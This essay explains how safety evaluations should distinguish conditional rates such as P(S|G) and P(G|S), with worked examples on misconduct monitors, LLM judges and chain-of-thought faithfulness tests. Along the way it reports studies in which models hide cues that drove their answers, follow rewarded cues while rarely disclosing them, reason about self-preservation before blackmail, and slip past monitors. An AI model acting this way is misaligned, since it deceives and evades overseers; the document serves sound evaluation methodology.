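# Success given good process and good process given success: which conditional rate a safety evaluation measures

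## Two conditional rates from one table of results

Safety evaluations of AI systems often record two facts about each run, which is one attempt by a system at one task. The first is whether the process was good, such as whether the system reasoned validly or kept to the rules. The second is whether the run succeeded, such as by producing a correct answer or finishing the task. An evaluator can calculate two conditional rates from these facts. Success given good process is the share of runs with a good process that succeeded. Good process given success is the share of successful runs that had a good process.

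Both rates are conditional probabilities, meaning that each is a proportion of the runs that meet some condition. They sound alike and have the same numerator, but they can differ widely, and an evaluator who confuses them can reach the wrong verdict on a system.

We can compute both conditional rates from four counts, which we get by sorting runs according to whether the process was good (G) and whether the run succeeded (S). Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs have a good process, 90% of those succeed, and 10% of the other 800 succeed anyway, by luck or by a shortcut.

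| | Success (S) | Failure | All runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good process (G) | 180 (a) | 20 (b) | 200 |
| Bad process | 80 (c) | 720 (d) | 800 |
| All runs | 260 | 740 | 1,000 (N) |

The rate of success given good process, written P(S|G), comes from the top row of the table. Of the 200 sound runs, 180 succeeded, so the rate is a/(a+b), or 90%. The rate of good process given success, P(G|S), comes from the left-hand column. Of the 260 successful runs, 180 were sound, so the rate is a/(a+c), or 69%. The joint rate, a/N, is the share of all runs that were both sound and successful, here 18%. A base rate is the share of all runs that have a given property. In this table, it is 20% for good process and 26% for success.

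If only 50 of the 1,000 runs are sound and the success rates stay the same, 45 sound runs (90%) and 95 of the 950 unsound runs (10%) succeed. P(G|S) is then 45/140, or 32%. Most successes now come from bad process, even though good process leads to success as often as before. Successes split evenly when 10% of runs are sound, with 90 from each group. A developer asking how often sound reasoning succeeds needs the 90% figure, while a user with a finished answer needs P(G|S), which is 69% or 32% depending on how common sound runs are.

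### Bayes' rule from the counts

The conversion from one rate to the other follows directly from the table. Start with P(G|S) = a/(a+c). The count a is the number of runs, times the share that are sound, times the share of those that succeed: 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 180. The count c comes from the unsound runs in the same way: 1,000 × 0.80 × 0.10 = 80. Substitute both, and the 1,000 cancels:

P(G|S) = P(G) × P(S|G) / [P(G) × P(S|G) + P(not G) × P(S|not G)]

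Bayes' rule gives P(G|S), the rate of good process among successful runs, from the base rate of good process, the success rate of sound runs (P(S|G)) and the success rate of unsound runs. An evaluator who publishes only P(S|G) has supplied one of these three inputs, which is not enough for readers to calculate P(G|S).

The rule is easier to apply in one's head with odds. In the original example, the odds of a run being sound are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A sound run is nine times as likely to succeed as an unsound one, so the odds among the successes are 9 to 4, or 69%, as before. With 50 sound runs instead of 200, the odds are 1 to 19 among all runs and 9 to 19 among the successes, or 32%.

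Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use the same quantities to study mathematical reasoning. They write α for the probability of a correct answer when the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before its answer) is correct, β for the probability when it is not, and p<sub>c</sub> for the share of chains that are correct. The overall success rate is p<sub>c</sub>α + (1 − p<sub>c</sub>)β, which is the denominator of Bayes' rule. With the numbers above, it is 0.26. They also compute P(G|S) directly, as the share of a problem's correct answers that have correct reasoning, and average it over problems so that each has equal weight. Pooling all the runs first would generally give a different number, and can even reverse a comparison between two systems, an effect known as Simpson's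 reversal.

A shorter identity also comes out of the table:

P(G|S) / P(S|G) = P(G) / P(S)

If some runs are both sound and successful, P(S|G) and P(G|S) are equal only when sound runs and successful runs are equally common. When successful runs are more common than sound ones, P(G|S) is lower than P(S|G). This is usual when a system fairly often gets the right result in a wrong way.

The direction of the association, at least, is the same both ways. If sound runs succeed more often than runs in general, then successful runs are sound more often than runs in general, and by the same factor. In the example, that factor is about 3.5 (90% against 26%, and 69% against 20%). But establishing the direction requires a base rate. Krämer and Gigerenzer (2005), in *How to Confuse with Statistics*, collected German headlines whose writers had skipped this step. The newspaper *Bild* called women the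 more disoriented drivers because women were at the wheel of most cars found entering a one-way street the wrong way. Without the share of women among all drivers on those streets, that figure doesn't support the claim. Likewise, if 20% of all runs are sound, finding that 69% of successes were sound means that sound runs succeed more often than unsound ones. If 80% of all runs were sound, the same 69% would mean that sound runs succeed less often.

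### Confusion of the inverse

Treating P(A|B) as though it were P(B|A) is called confusion of the inverse. Lawyers call one version of it the prosecutor's fallacy. In one of the best-known cases, an English jury wrongly convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, in 1999 of murdering her two infant sons, after a medical expert witness put the frequency of two cot deaths in a family like hers at 1 in 73 million.

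The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected to the figure of 1 in 73 million because the witness had obtained it by squaring the rate for a single cot death. Squaring is valid only if such deaths occur independently within a family, and unknown genetic or environmental factors may well make a second death much more likely after a first. The society also noted that some journalists had wrongly reported the figure as the chance that the deaths were accidental.

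Even a correct figure would not have supported that reading. It would have been the probability of two cot deaths in such a family, but the jury needed the probability of cot death given that two children had died. Double murder is also very rare. In the society's words, "What matters is the relative likelihood of the deaths under each explanation". The journalists had, in effect, read one row of a two-by-two table and ignored the other. An evaluator who learns that sound runs nearly always succeed makes the same mistake by concluding that successful runs are nearly always sound.

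### Recall, precision and specificity

The terms used to describe tests apply to the same table if the rows show whether a case is real (a tumour, a lie, a broken rule) and the columns show whether a test detects it. Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity and others the true positive rate, is the share of real cases that the test detects. Precision is the share of the test's detections that are real cases. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test does not detect, and one minus specificity is the false positive rate. A change in the base rate does not by itself change recall or specificity, because they are rates within a row, but it does change precision, which is a rate within a column.

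The 1,000 runs fit this description if we treat success as a test for good process. The test's recall (180/200) and specificity (720/800) are both 90%. Its precision is 69% when a fifth of the runs have good process and 32% when a twentieth do.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) includes a calculation that falls between those two. The benchmark tests monitors that try to predict from an AI agent's early steps whether it will do something unethical. In the calculation, 8 of 100 user queries are malicious, and a detector with 90% recall and 90% specificity catches about 7 of them. It also wrongly flags about 9 of the other 92, so only 44% of its flags are correct. The 8% comes from studies of real user queries. *PreAct-Bench* uses it as the nearest available stand-in for how often models misbehave, and acknowledges that the two differ.

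The base rate has a large effect on the benchmark's results. Half of its 1,000 trajectories are unethical, and on that even split Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, has an average F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.84 and misses only 14% of the unethical trajectories. At a base rate of 8%, though, its precision is 35%, so about two in three flags would be false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has 100% precision at the same base rate but misses 31% of the unethical trajectories. None of the models tested met the benchmark's fairly lenient standard of missing at most a quarter of unethical trajectories with at least 70% precision.

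Even experienced doctors can confuse the two rates. Krämer and Gigerenzer describe a study of German doctors with an average of 14 years in practice. The researchers told them that a screening test for colorectal cancer had a sensitivity of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%, and that 0.3% of people had the disease, then asked how likely a person with a positive result was to have cancer. The right answer is about 5%. The doctors' answers ranged from 1% to 99%, and about half said either 50%, the sensitivity, or 47%, the sensitivity minus the false positive rate.

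Conditional rates are much easier to work out from counts. In another experiment, 48 experienced doctors worked on a breast cancer example. Half were given conditional probabilities and half the same facts as whole numbers of women. Very few in the probability group got the correct answer of about 8%, while most of those given counts were right or close. Krämer and Gigerenzer's explanation is that every count refers to the same group of women, whereas a sensitivity refers to the sick and a false positive rate to the healthy, so the reader has to keep switching between them. This is a reason for safety evaluations to publish the four counts, from which a reader can work out any of the rates.

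### The table in four fields

Process supervision, which means training or scoring a model on its reasoning steps as well as its final answer, matches the table most closely. Good process is valid reasoning and success is a correct answer, though a data set may still lack one of the four counts. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the earliest faulty step in 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, which has grade-school problems, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, which has Olympiad-level problems. P(G|S) is therefore 96.5% on GSM8K and 48.2% on Omni-MATH.

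P(S|G) cannot be calculated from those counts. The researchers deliberately balanced right and wrong answers, so the success rate in the data reflects their design. They also discarded the solutions (under 1%) that had a wrong answer but no faulty step, which sets b to zero. With the remaining solutions, a/(a+b) would be 100% on every problem set, however good or bad the models were.

The terms "success" and "good process" fit less well in tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, which measure whether a model's written reasoning reflects what drove its answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, add a cue to a question to point the model to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They keep the cases where the model switches to the cued answer, and a second model judges whether the reasoning describes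 the cue's effect. The two events are the cue's influence and the disclosure of that influence. Neither is success, and a model that follows the cue usually answers wrongly. Disclosure is the good process, and it should occur when the cue has influenced the answer. The main results report recall, with DeepSeek-R1 disclosing the professor's influence in 59% of the answers that switched, and an appendix reports precision.

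In an interpretability audit, researchers look inside a model for a signal that goes with a property of interest. One common signal is a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components. Researchers usually work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it, which gives evidence about precision. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured recall instead. They had language models write new texts resembling a feature's activating examples and checked whether the feature fired on them. Many features that looked interpretable often failed to fire on the new texts.

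The terms "success" and "good process" fit red-teaming even less well. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke a system into misbehaving, so a successful attack is a failure of the system. The useful pair is misconduct and evidence of misconduct, such as a flag from a monitor (a person or model that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags a property of interest). *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores monitors by their miss rate among cases of real misbehaviour (one minus recall) and their false alarm rate among benign cases (one minus specificity). Both are rates within a row of the table, so calculating precision from them also requires the base rate of misbehaviour from another source.

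| Field | The two events | Outcome or evidence, given the underlying fact | Underlying fact, given the outcome or evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process supervision | The reasoning is valid; the final answer is correct | Share of validly reasoned runs that reach the correct answer | Share of correct answers with valid reasoning behind them |
| Chain-of-thought faithfulness | A cue influenced the answer; the reasoning discloses it | Share of cue-driven answers whose reasoning discloses the cue (recall) | Share of disclosures in which the cue really drove the answer (precision) |
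| Interpretability audits | The property is present; the internal signal fires | Share of cases with the property in which the signal fires (recall) | Share of firings in which the property is present (precision) |
| Red-teaming | The system misbehaved; a monitor or judge flags it | Share of misbehaving runs that draw a flag (recall) | Share of flagged runs in which the system misbehaved (precision) |

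## Choosing which rate to measure and what to count

An evaluator can calculate any of these rates from the four counts, so the choice depends on what somebody will do with the number. Official guidance can leave that choice open. For example, the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover how to interpret results. Five common decisions each require a different rate.

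| Decision | Rate it needs | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward successful runs in training | Success given good process, compared with success given bad process | a/(a+b) against c/(c+d) |
| Accept a finished result | Good process given success | a/(a+c) |
| Act on an alarm | Precision at the base rate of real use | Correct flags / all flags, in the mix of cases met in use |
| Rely on misconduct being noticed | Recall | Flagged misconduct / all misconduct |
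| Rank systems | Joint rate, or conditional rates within like groups | a/N, or the same rate on the same kind of task |

### Why the decisions need different rates

A developer who rewards correct answers in training usually hopes that sound reasoning will become more common too. Suppose training makes the model more likely to produce runs like its successful ones. In the earlier table, sound runs make up 20% of all runs but 69% of the rewarded ones, so training would reinforce sound reasoning. But if sound runs succeed 60% of the time and the rest use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time, sound runs make up only 14% of the rewarded ones, and training reinforces the shortcut. P(S|G) alone isn't enough to predict this, because with the same 60%, training would reinforce sound reasoning if unsound runs succeeded only 10% of the time.

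Someone accepting a finished result knows that the run succeeded but not how, so the relevant rate is P(G|S). The rate should also be conditioned on anything else the user knows. On the problem sets that Zheng and colleagues checked, P(G|S) was about twice as high for grade-school mathematics as for Olympiad problems, so a user with an Olympiad solution should use the Olympiad figure.

To decide how to act on an alarm, an evaluator needs to know the detector's precision, which depends on how common misconduct will be in real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes one way to estimate that rate, by running the new model on simulated deployment conversations and having another model grade them. Across categories of misbehaviour, the forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the rates later seen in production. Such forecasts are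 useful, but errors of that size leave precision very uncertain. For the earlier detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity, precision would fall from 44% to 13% if the true base rate were a fifth of the assumed 8%, and rise to 86% if it were five times higher. An evaluator should therefore report precision over a range of base rates.

A company that leaves an agent unsupervised because it expects a monitor to catch any misconduct is relying on recall, the share of misconduct that the monitor flags. An evaluator can't measure recall by reviewing the monitor's alarms, because the denominator includes misconduct that raised no alarm. The evaluator needs cases known independently to be misconduct, such as ones planted for the test. Of the monitors in *PreAct-Bench*, GPT-5.4 has perfect precision and better suits someone who acts on alarms, while Gemma3-27B misses fewer cases and is the better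 choice for someone who relies on misconduct being noticed. Gemma's F1 score is slightly higher (0.84 against 0.82), but that doesn't determine which monitor is better for either use.

Ranking systems by P(G|S) can mislead because each system's rate is calculated over its own successes. Suppose system X succeeds on 300 of 1,000 tasks, 240 of them soundly, and system Y succeeds on 600 of the same tasks, 420 of them soundly. X has the higher P(G|S), at 80% against 70%, but Y has more sound successes, with a joint rate of 42% against 24%. Y also has 180 unsound successes against X's 60, and the ranking should count these too if they do harm. If the two systems attempted different tasks, even the joint rate could mislead, and the evaluator should compare them separately on each kind of task.

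### Observing a good process and imposing one

P(S|G) is the success rate among runs in which the process happened to be good. A developer who plans to force a good process on every run, say with a new prompt or a mandatory check, needs to know how often runs would succeed under that change. Statisticians write that rate as P(S|do(G)), where "do" means that someone sets the process instead of observing it.

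The two rates differ when something else affects both process and success, as task difficulty often does. Imagine 500 easy tasks and 500 hard ones. A system succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, whether or not its reasoning is sound. It reasons soundly on 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. The 500 sound runs then contain 390 successes (78%), and the 500 unsound runs contain 210 (42%). Imposing sound reasoning on every run would leave the overall success rate unchanged at 60%, even though the gap between 78% and 42% makes sound reasoning look very valuable.

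The observed rate is enough for deciding whether to accept a result or act on an alarm, because nobody is changing the process. Deciding whether to require a process calls for the imposed rate. For training, the right rate depends on the method. In this example, a method that compares runs on the same task would show no advantage for sound runs, despite the large gap in the pooled figures.

Shared training can mislead in the same way as task difficulty. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) concerns models that make navigation decisions, some of them trained to write out their reasoning first. Comparing models trained with and without reasoning can't establish that the reasoning causes the decisions, since the same training signal might produce both. The researchers replaced the reasoning and checked whether the decision changed. In one version they kept the text plausible and reversed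 only its conclusion about direction, to check that the model was following the reasoning and not just copying a phrase like "turn right". They concluded that the reasoning drives the decisions when the model writes it first.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, and collected 20 chains of thought ending in blackmail from each of four models. Some contained sentences about self-preservation, such as one placing the model's survival above ethics. The researchers removed these sentences, regenerated the rest many times, and kept the continuations in which the idea never came back. The distribution of outcomes barely changed, although a reader who saw only the original chains might take self-preservation for the motive. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

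### Tests that edit the reasoning

In the best-known tests of this kind, Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered a model's reasoning in four ways and checked its answers (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023). They cut the reasoning short, reworded it, replaced it with rows of dots, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. The main model had 175 billion parameters, and the questions came from eight multiple-choice tasks.

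If cutting the reasoning short leaves the answer unchanged, the model had probably settled on the answer already. On three tasks, two of them sets of grade-school science questions, the answers with and without reasoning differed less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, they differed more than 60% of the time. Inserting mistakes into the reasoning ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which is evidence against hidden codes in the wording. Replacing it with rows of dots gave no improvement over answering without reasoning, evidence that extra computation alone doesn't help.

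These tests measure how often the answer changes when someone imposes different reasoning, not how much reasoning helps. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one point, yet it influenced the answers more than on any other task except AQuA. Reasoning can also influence an answer without being a full account of how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal process.

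When a test alters a model's reasoning and the answer stays the same, the result is harder to interpret with newer models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine models trained to reason at length. The models nearly always recovered the right answer, often writing something like "Wait, no" just after the insertion and then correcting it. A model that corrects a mistake has read it, but a test that checks only the final answer would count the reasoning as ignored. Redundancy can produce the same error. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing a single step usually made no meaningful difference, which the researchers attributed to other steps carrying the same information.

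*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a more formal version of the test, based on the average treatment effect. This is the difference between how often an outcome occurs when someone imposes a condition and how often it occurs when they withhold it. Here the condition is an intact reasoning step, and the alternative is the same step with its numbers slightly altered. The researchers test each step both with the earlier steps intact and with those altered too, which can reveal influence that the intact earlier steps would mask.

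How an evaluator imposes a process also affects the result. Macar and colleagues found that inserting sentences discouraging blackmail had little effect when the sentences were handwritten or taken from other chains of thought. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. Inserted text may therefore have a weak effect because the insertion is unnatural.

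Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared two ways of testing how much a model relies on its stated reasoning steps, using the same items for both. Each item had a model follow a chain of two to six made-up facts and state each intermediate result. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, replacing a stated result in the text changed the final answer to the predicted alternative in 88% of cases. Leaving the text alone and swapping in the model's internal activity from a run with a different intermediate result did so in 77% of cases. The researchers conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps. Some of the gap may instead come from the internal method missing real effects, since even swapping the activity for the underlying fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time.

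### What to record

An evaluation that may have to serve several of these decisions should record the following for each system and each kind of task:

- All four counts. If nobody measured a cell, the record should leave it blank, because a zero would look like a finding.
- Excluded runs, with the reasons. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B but just 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The smaller model's rate fell from 68% on two-step items to 30% on six-step items, so its overall figure of 55% depends heavily on which items survived.
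- How each label was assigned: who or what judged the run, by what definition, and what the judge could see. A judge that sees a correct final answer may be more lenient about the reasoning behind it.
- An interval for each rate, based on that rate's own denominator. With 180 sound runs among 260 successes, the 95% interval for P(G|S) is about 63% to 75%. With a tenth of the data, 18 among 26, it is 50% to 83%, although the evaluator ran 100 tasks.

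### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Judges make mistakes, and when the judge is a language model its mistakes can shift a rate by a predictable amount. Let t be the true share of runs with some property. The judge's positives include the real cases it detects and the non-cases it wrongly flags:

observed = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

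If a judge has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, an observed rate of 30% implies a true rate of 0.20/0.80, or 25%. An observed rate of 10% implies a true rate of zero, because the judge would flag 10% of runs even if none had the property. A true gap of 10 points between two systems would appear as 8 points.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two authors of a 1978 paper. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to language models that judge other models' answers. The evaluator estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, meaning runs that both humans and the judge have labelled. That adds uncertainty, which the interval has to include. If n is the number of judged runs, and the calibration set has m₁ real cases and m₀ non-cases, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

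[observed(1 − observed)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

If the observed 30% comes from 1,000 judged runs, with 100 human-labelled calibration runs of each kind, the corrected rate is 25%, give or take about 7 points. Judging a million more runs would only reduce that margin to about 6 points, since most of the uncertainty comes from the human-labelled set. In this example, having humans label more non-cases helps more than having them label more cases, because non-cases make up most of the runs.

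*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether two peer-review items were similar, across 65,704 pairs. On 164 calibration pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%. The specificity comes from three errors in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%. For a rare property, that range could matter more than anything else in the calculation. The researchers resampled both error rates to compute their intervals.

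The formula is valid only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance. At exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, and just above 1 it turns small errors into large ones. If the observed rate is below the judge's false positive rate, the corrected rate is negative. Evaluators usually report this as zero, but the negative result may come from a wrong estimate of specificity.

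A less visible failure occurs when the judge's error rates differ between the calibration runs and the runs under evaluation. Changing the model can cause this and do a lot of damage, though a change in the base rate alone does none. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge was close to chance on Gemma's answers and noticeably better on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

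PPI++, an alternative method, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge's scores only to refine them. In Fiedler's biology case it got the direction right, but its estimate of about 15 points overstated the gap. Lee and colleagues show that methods in this family become biased when the calibration set has a different true rate from the runs being evaluated, so the human-labelled runs should be a random sample of those runs.

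To correct P(G|S) for the judge's errors, an evaluator needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity among successful runs. Error rates measured on all runs could be wrong here if the judge is more lenient when the answer is correct.

### How the mistakes appear in a write-up

When the denominator is missing, the result is typically a bare count or an unexplained percentage. For example, "Reviewers found 80 unsound successes" could describe the earlier table, where those 80 runs are 8% of all runs, 10% of the unsound runs and 31% of the successes. Readers need to know which group a percentage is taken from before they can use it for any of the five decisions.

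Readers can easily see from the description of the data that half the cases in a test set involve misconduct, but they may not see how this affects the headline figure. The detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity has 90% precision on such a set, or nine correct flags for every false one. To find its precision in real use, readers can multiply those 9-to-1 odds by the odds of misconduct there (8 to 92), which gives odds of 72 to 92, or 44% precision. Sensitivity and specificity need no such conversion, provided that the test cases resemble the real ones.

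Evaluators who inspect only successes tend to write that they "reviewed the correct solutions" and found most of them sound. This gives a and c, which are enough to calculate P(G|S) but can't show whether sound reasoning makes success more likely. Selecting on success can be reasonable if the claim is limited to the kind of cases selected. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had solved, so that any later error would come from the inserted text. Their high recovery rates therefore apply to problems well within the models' abilities, and a model might recover much less often on problems it can barely solve.

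## Chain of thought: disclosure given influence and influence given disclosure

The standard test of chain-of-thought faithfulness also counts only the runs in which a cue changed the answer. Its score is therefore recall, P(disclosed | influenced). A reader who wants to know whether a disclosed influence was real needs precision, P(influenced | disclosed). Chua and Evans tested three models trained to reason at length, and for one cue the model with the highest recall had by far the lowest precision.

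### The cue test, step by step

Turpin et al. developed the test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models towards particular answers, for instance by giving them worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models' explanations rarely mentioned the bias, even when it had changed the answer. Later versions use different cues and judges but mostly follow the same steps. Researchers ask each question without the cue and then with it, keep the answers that switch to the cued option, and have a judge count how many disclose the cue's influence.

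If a model switches its answer on 100 of 1,000 questions and discloses the cue in 30 of those, its score is 30%. The score would be the same whether the model credited the cue in all of the other 900 questions or in none.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises the best-known recent results, which come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Averaged over all types of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cue in 25% of the answers it had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. But on a more worrying group of cues, including a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude disclosed more often than R1 (41% against 19%). The ranking of models can therefore depend on the cue, even when the same conditional rate is measured. The chains of thought that left out the cue were on average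 much longer than those that disclosed it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models in training for choosing wrong answers that a cue pointed to. The models learned to follow the cue in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test environments they disclosed it less than 2% of the time. Precision would be almost useless here, because when a cue drives 99% of answers, nearly any disclosure is true, however rare disclosures are. Recall shows the problem because it is low when models rarely disclose a cue they follow.

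*CRoS* (2026) still uses this test to evaluate its proposed training method, which is meant to make reasoning more faithful. Its cues suggest wrong answers. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue, and makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to reach the cued answer by guessing. This gives better evidence that the cue caused each switch, but the denominator is still the switched answers.

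### The professor cue in both directions

Chua and Evans also calculated precision, by having their judge look for disclosures in answers that had not switched. The table below covers the Stanford professor cue and the three reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering: Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, a Qwen model. The recall and precision figures are published, and the counts are calculated from them and each model's switch rate.

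| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the cued answer | 60 | 140 | 117 |
| Switched and disclosed | 41 | 83 | 55 |
| Disclosed without switching | 127 | 49 | 26 |
| All disclosures | 168 | 132 | 81 |
| Recall | 68.2% | 59.4% | 46.9% |
| Precision | 24.3% | 63.0% | 67.7% |
| False positive rate | 13.6% | 5.7% | 3.0% |

Gemini, for example, switched its answer on 60 questions and disclosed the professor's influence in 41 of them (68.2%). Those 41 make up 24.3% of its disclosures, so there must be about 168 in all, including about 127 in answers that did not switch. It is encouraging that Gemini usually discloses the influence when it follows the professor. But on these figures, a reader who sees Gemini attribute an answer to the professor should expect that the answer would usually have been the same anyway.

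Gemini has the highest recall, followed by DeepSeek and then Qwen, and the order is reversed for precision. Given the published margins of error, Gemini's lead over DeepSeek in recall and Qwen's lead over DeepSeek in precision could both be due to chance. The reversal between Gemini and Qwen is much too large to be due to chance.

Part of the gap in precision comes from the base rate, because Gemini switched about half as often as Qwen. Suppose Gemini had switched on 117 questions, as Qwen did, and disclosed at the same rates. It would have made 80 disclosures among the switched answers (68.2% of 117) and 120 among the rest (13.6% of 883), so its precision would be 80/200, or 40%. The base rate therefore accounts for about 16 of the 43 points between Gemini and Qwen. The rest reflects a difference in behaviour, since Gemini credited the professor more than four times as often as Qwen when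 its answer had not changed. At Qwen's switch rate, DeepSeek's precision would be 58%, so the models would stay in the same order.

The reversal does not occur with every cue. In another test, a black square marked the correct option in the worked examples and one option, possibly a wrong one, in the final question. Gemini had the highest recall of the three (35%) and the highest precision (88%), so pooling the cues would mix different patterns. The two rates can be far apart in models without this training. DeepSeek-V3, R1's counterpart, disclosed the professor's influence in 6.5% of its switched answers, but all of its few disclosures were in switched answers.

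### Influence without a switch

These precision figures rest on the doubtful assumption that a cue influences a model only when the model switches its answer. A cue can also make a model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway, or push it towards another answer without changing its choice. If the model discloses such an influence, the disclosure is true but is counted as false.

This could matter a great deal for the professor cue. Gemini's switch rate is 6.0% over all the questions used for precision, and 8.1% when Chua and Evans exclude questions where the professor favoured the model's original answer. The professor must therefore have agreed with the model on about a quarter of the questions, where no switch was possible. Gemini may have been unsure on some of these and relied on the professor's support. If that made half of its 127 apparently false disclosures accurate,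 its precision would be 62%.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) go further in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, arguing that, except in special cases, experiments of this kind don't provide reliable examples of uninfluenced answers, because the cue may have influenced an answer other than the one under study. They therefore don't report specificity. Precision has the same weakness because it also depends on identifying uninfluenced answers.

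Even the switched answers include a few that would have changed without the cue, since adding a neutral phrase to the prompt changed between 1% and 4% of answers. Recall also covers only influences strong enough to change the answer, and a model might disclose weaker ones more or less often.

One partial remedy is to measure how far the cue moves the model's probabilities. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a yes-or-no test counts a rise in an answer's probability from 49% to 51% as an influence, because the model's top answer changes, but ignores a rise from 1% to 49%. They instead measure the total shift in probability across the possible answers, which requires access to probabilities that developers of proprietary models don't always provide.

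### Models that mention everything

A model can get perfect recall by mentioning everything in its prompt. Siegel and colleagues make this point about a test similar to the cue test. Researchers insert a random word into a question and, if the prediction changes, check whether the explanation mentions the word. An explanation that repeats the whole question will always pass, but it doesn't show which words mattered.

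This problem appears in their results for Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and e-SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. When an inserted word changed the prediction, the explanation mentioned it 76% of the time on ECQA and 71% on e-SNLI, which makes the ECQA explanations look slightly more faithful. But the ECQA explanations were wordy and tended to mention inserted words whether or not they mattered. The correlation between a word's effect and its appearance in the explanation was only 0.08 on ECQA, against 0.41 on e-SNLI.

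Chua and Evans guard against this by telling their judge to ignore bare mentions of the cue and count only reasoning that makes clear the cue caused the model to choose the answer. They also asked the models without reasoning training to include all relevant factors. This did not significantly raise their disclosure rates, so verbosity alone is unlikely to explain the reasoning models' higher recall. Recall still needs a second measure beside it, because Gemini also made many disclosures in answers it had not switched.

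Several measures combine the two kinds of error in one number. Chua and Evans report F1. In a later paper, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), Siegel, Heess and colleagues use the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no facts, here whether the inserted word changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentions it. If k is the number of influenced cases divided by the number of uninfluenced ones, and FPR is the false positive rate, then

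phi = √k × (recall − FPR) / √[(k × recall + FPR) × (k × (1 − recall) + 1 − FPR)]

A model that mentions words at random, or mentions all of them, won't have a phi above zero on average. But phi depends on k, so it changes with the base rate even if the model's recall and false positive rate stay the same.

For this reason, Siegel and colleagues also propose a measure that does not depend on the base rate. They prompt a model for explanations at different levels of detail, plot recall against the false positive rate (FPR) for each, and take the area under the curve. An area of 0.5 means that the mentions carry no information, and an area of 1 is a perfect score. With only one level of detail, as in the professor test, the area is (1 + recall − FPR)/2. The three measures give the following results for the professor cue.

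| Model | F1 | Phi | Area from one point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 36% | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Qwen | 55% | 0.52 | 0.72 |

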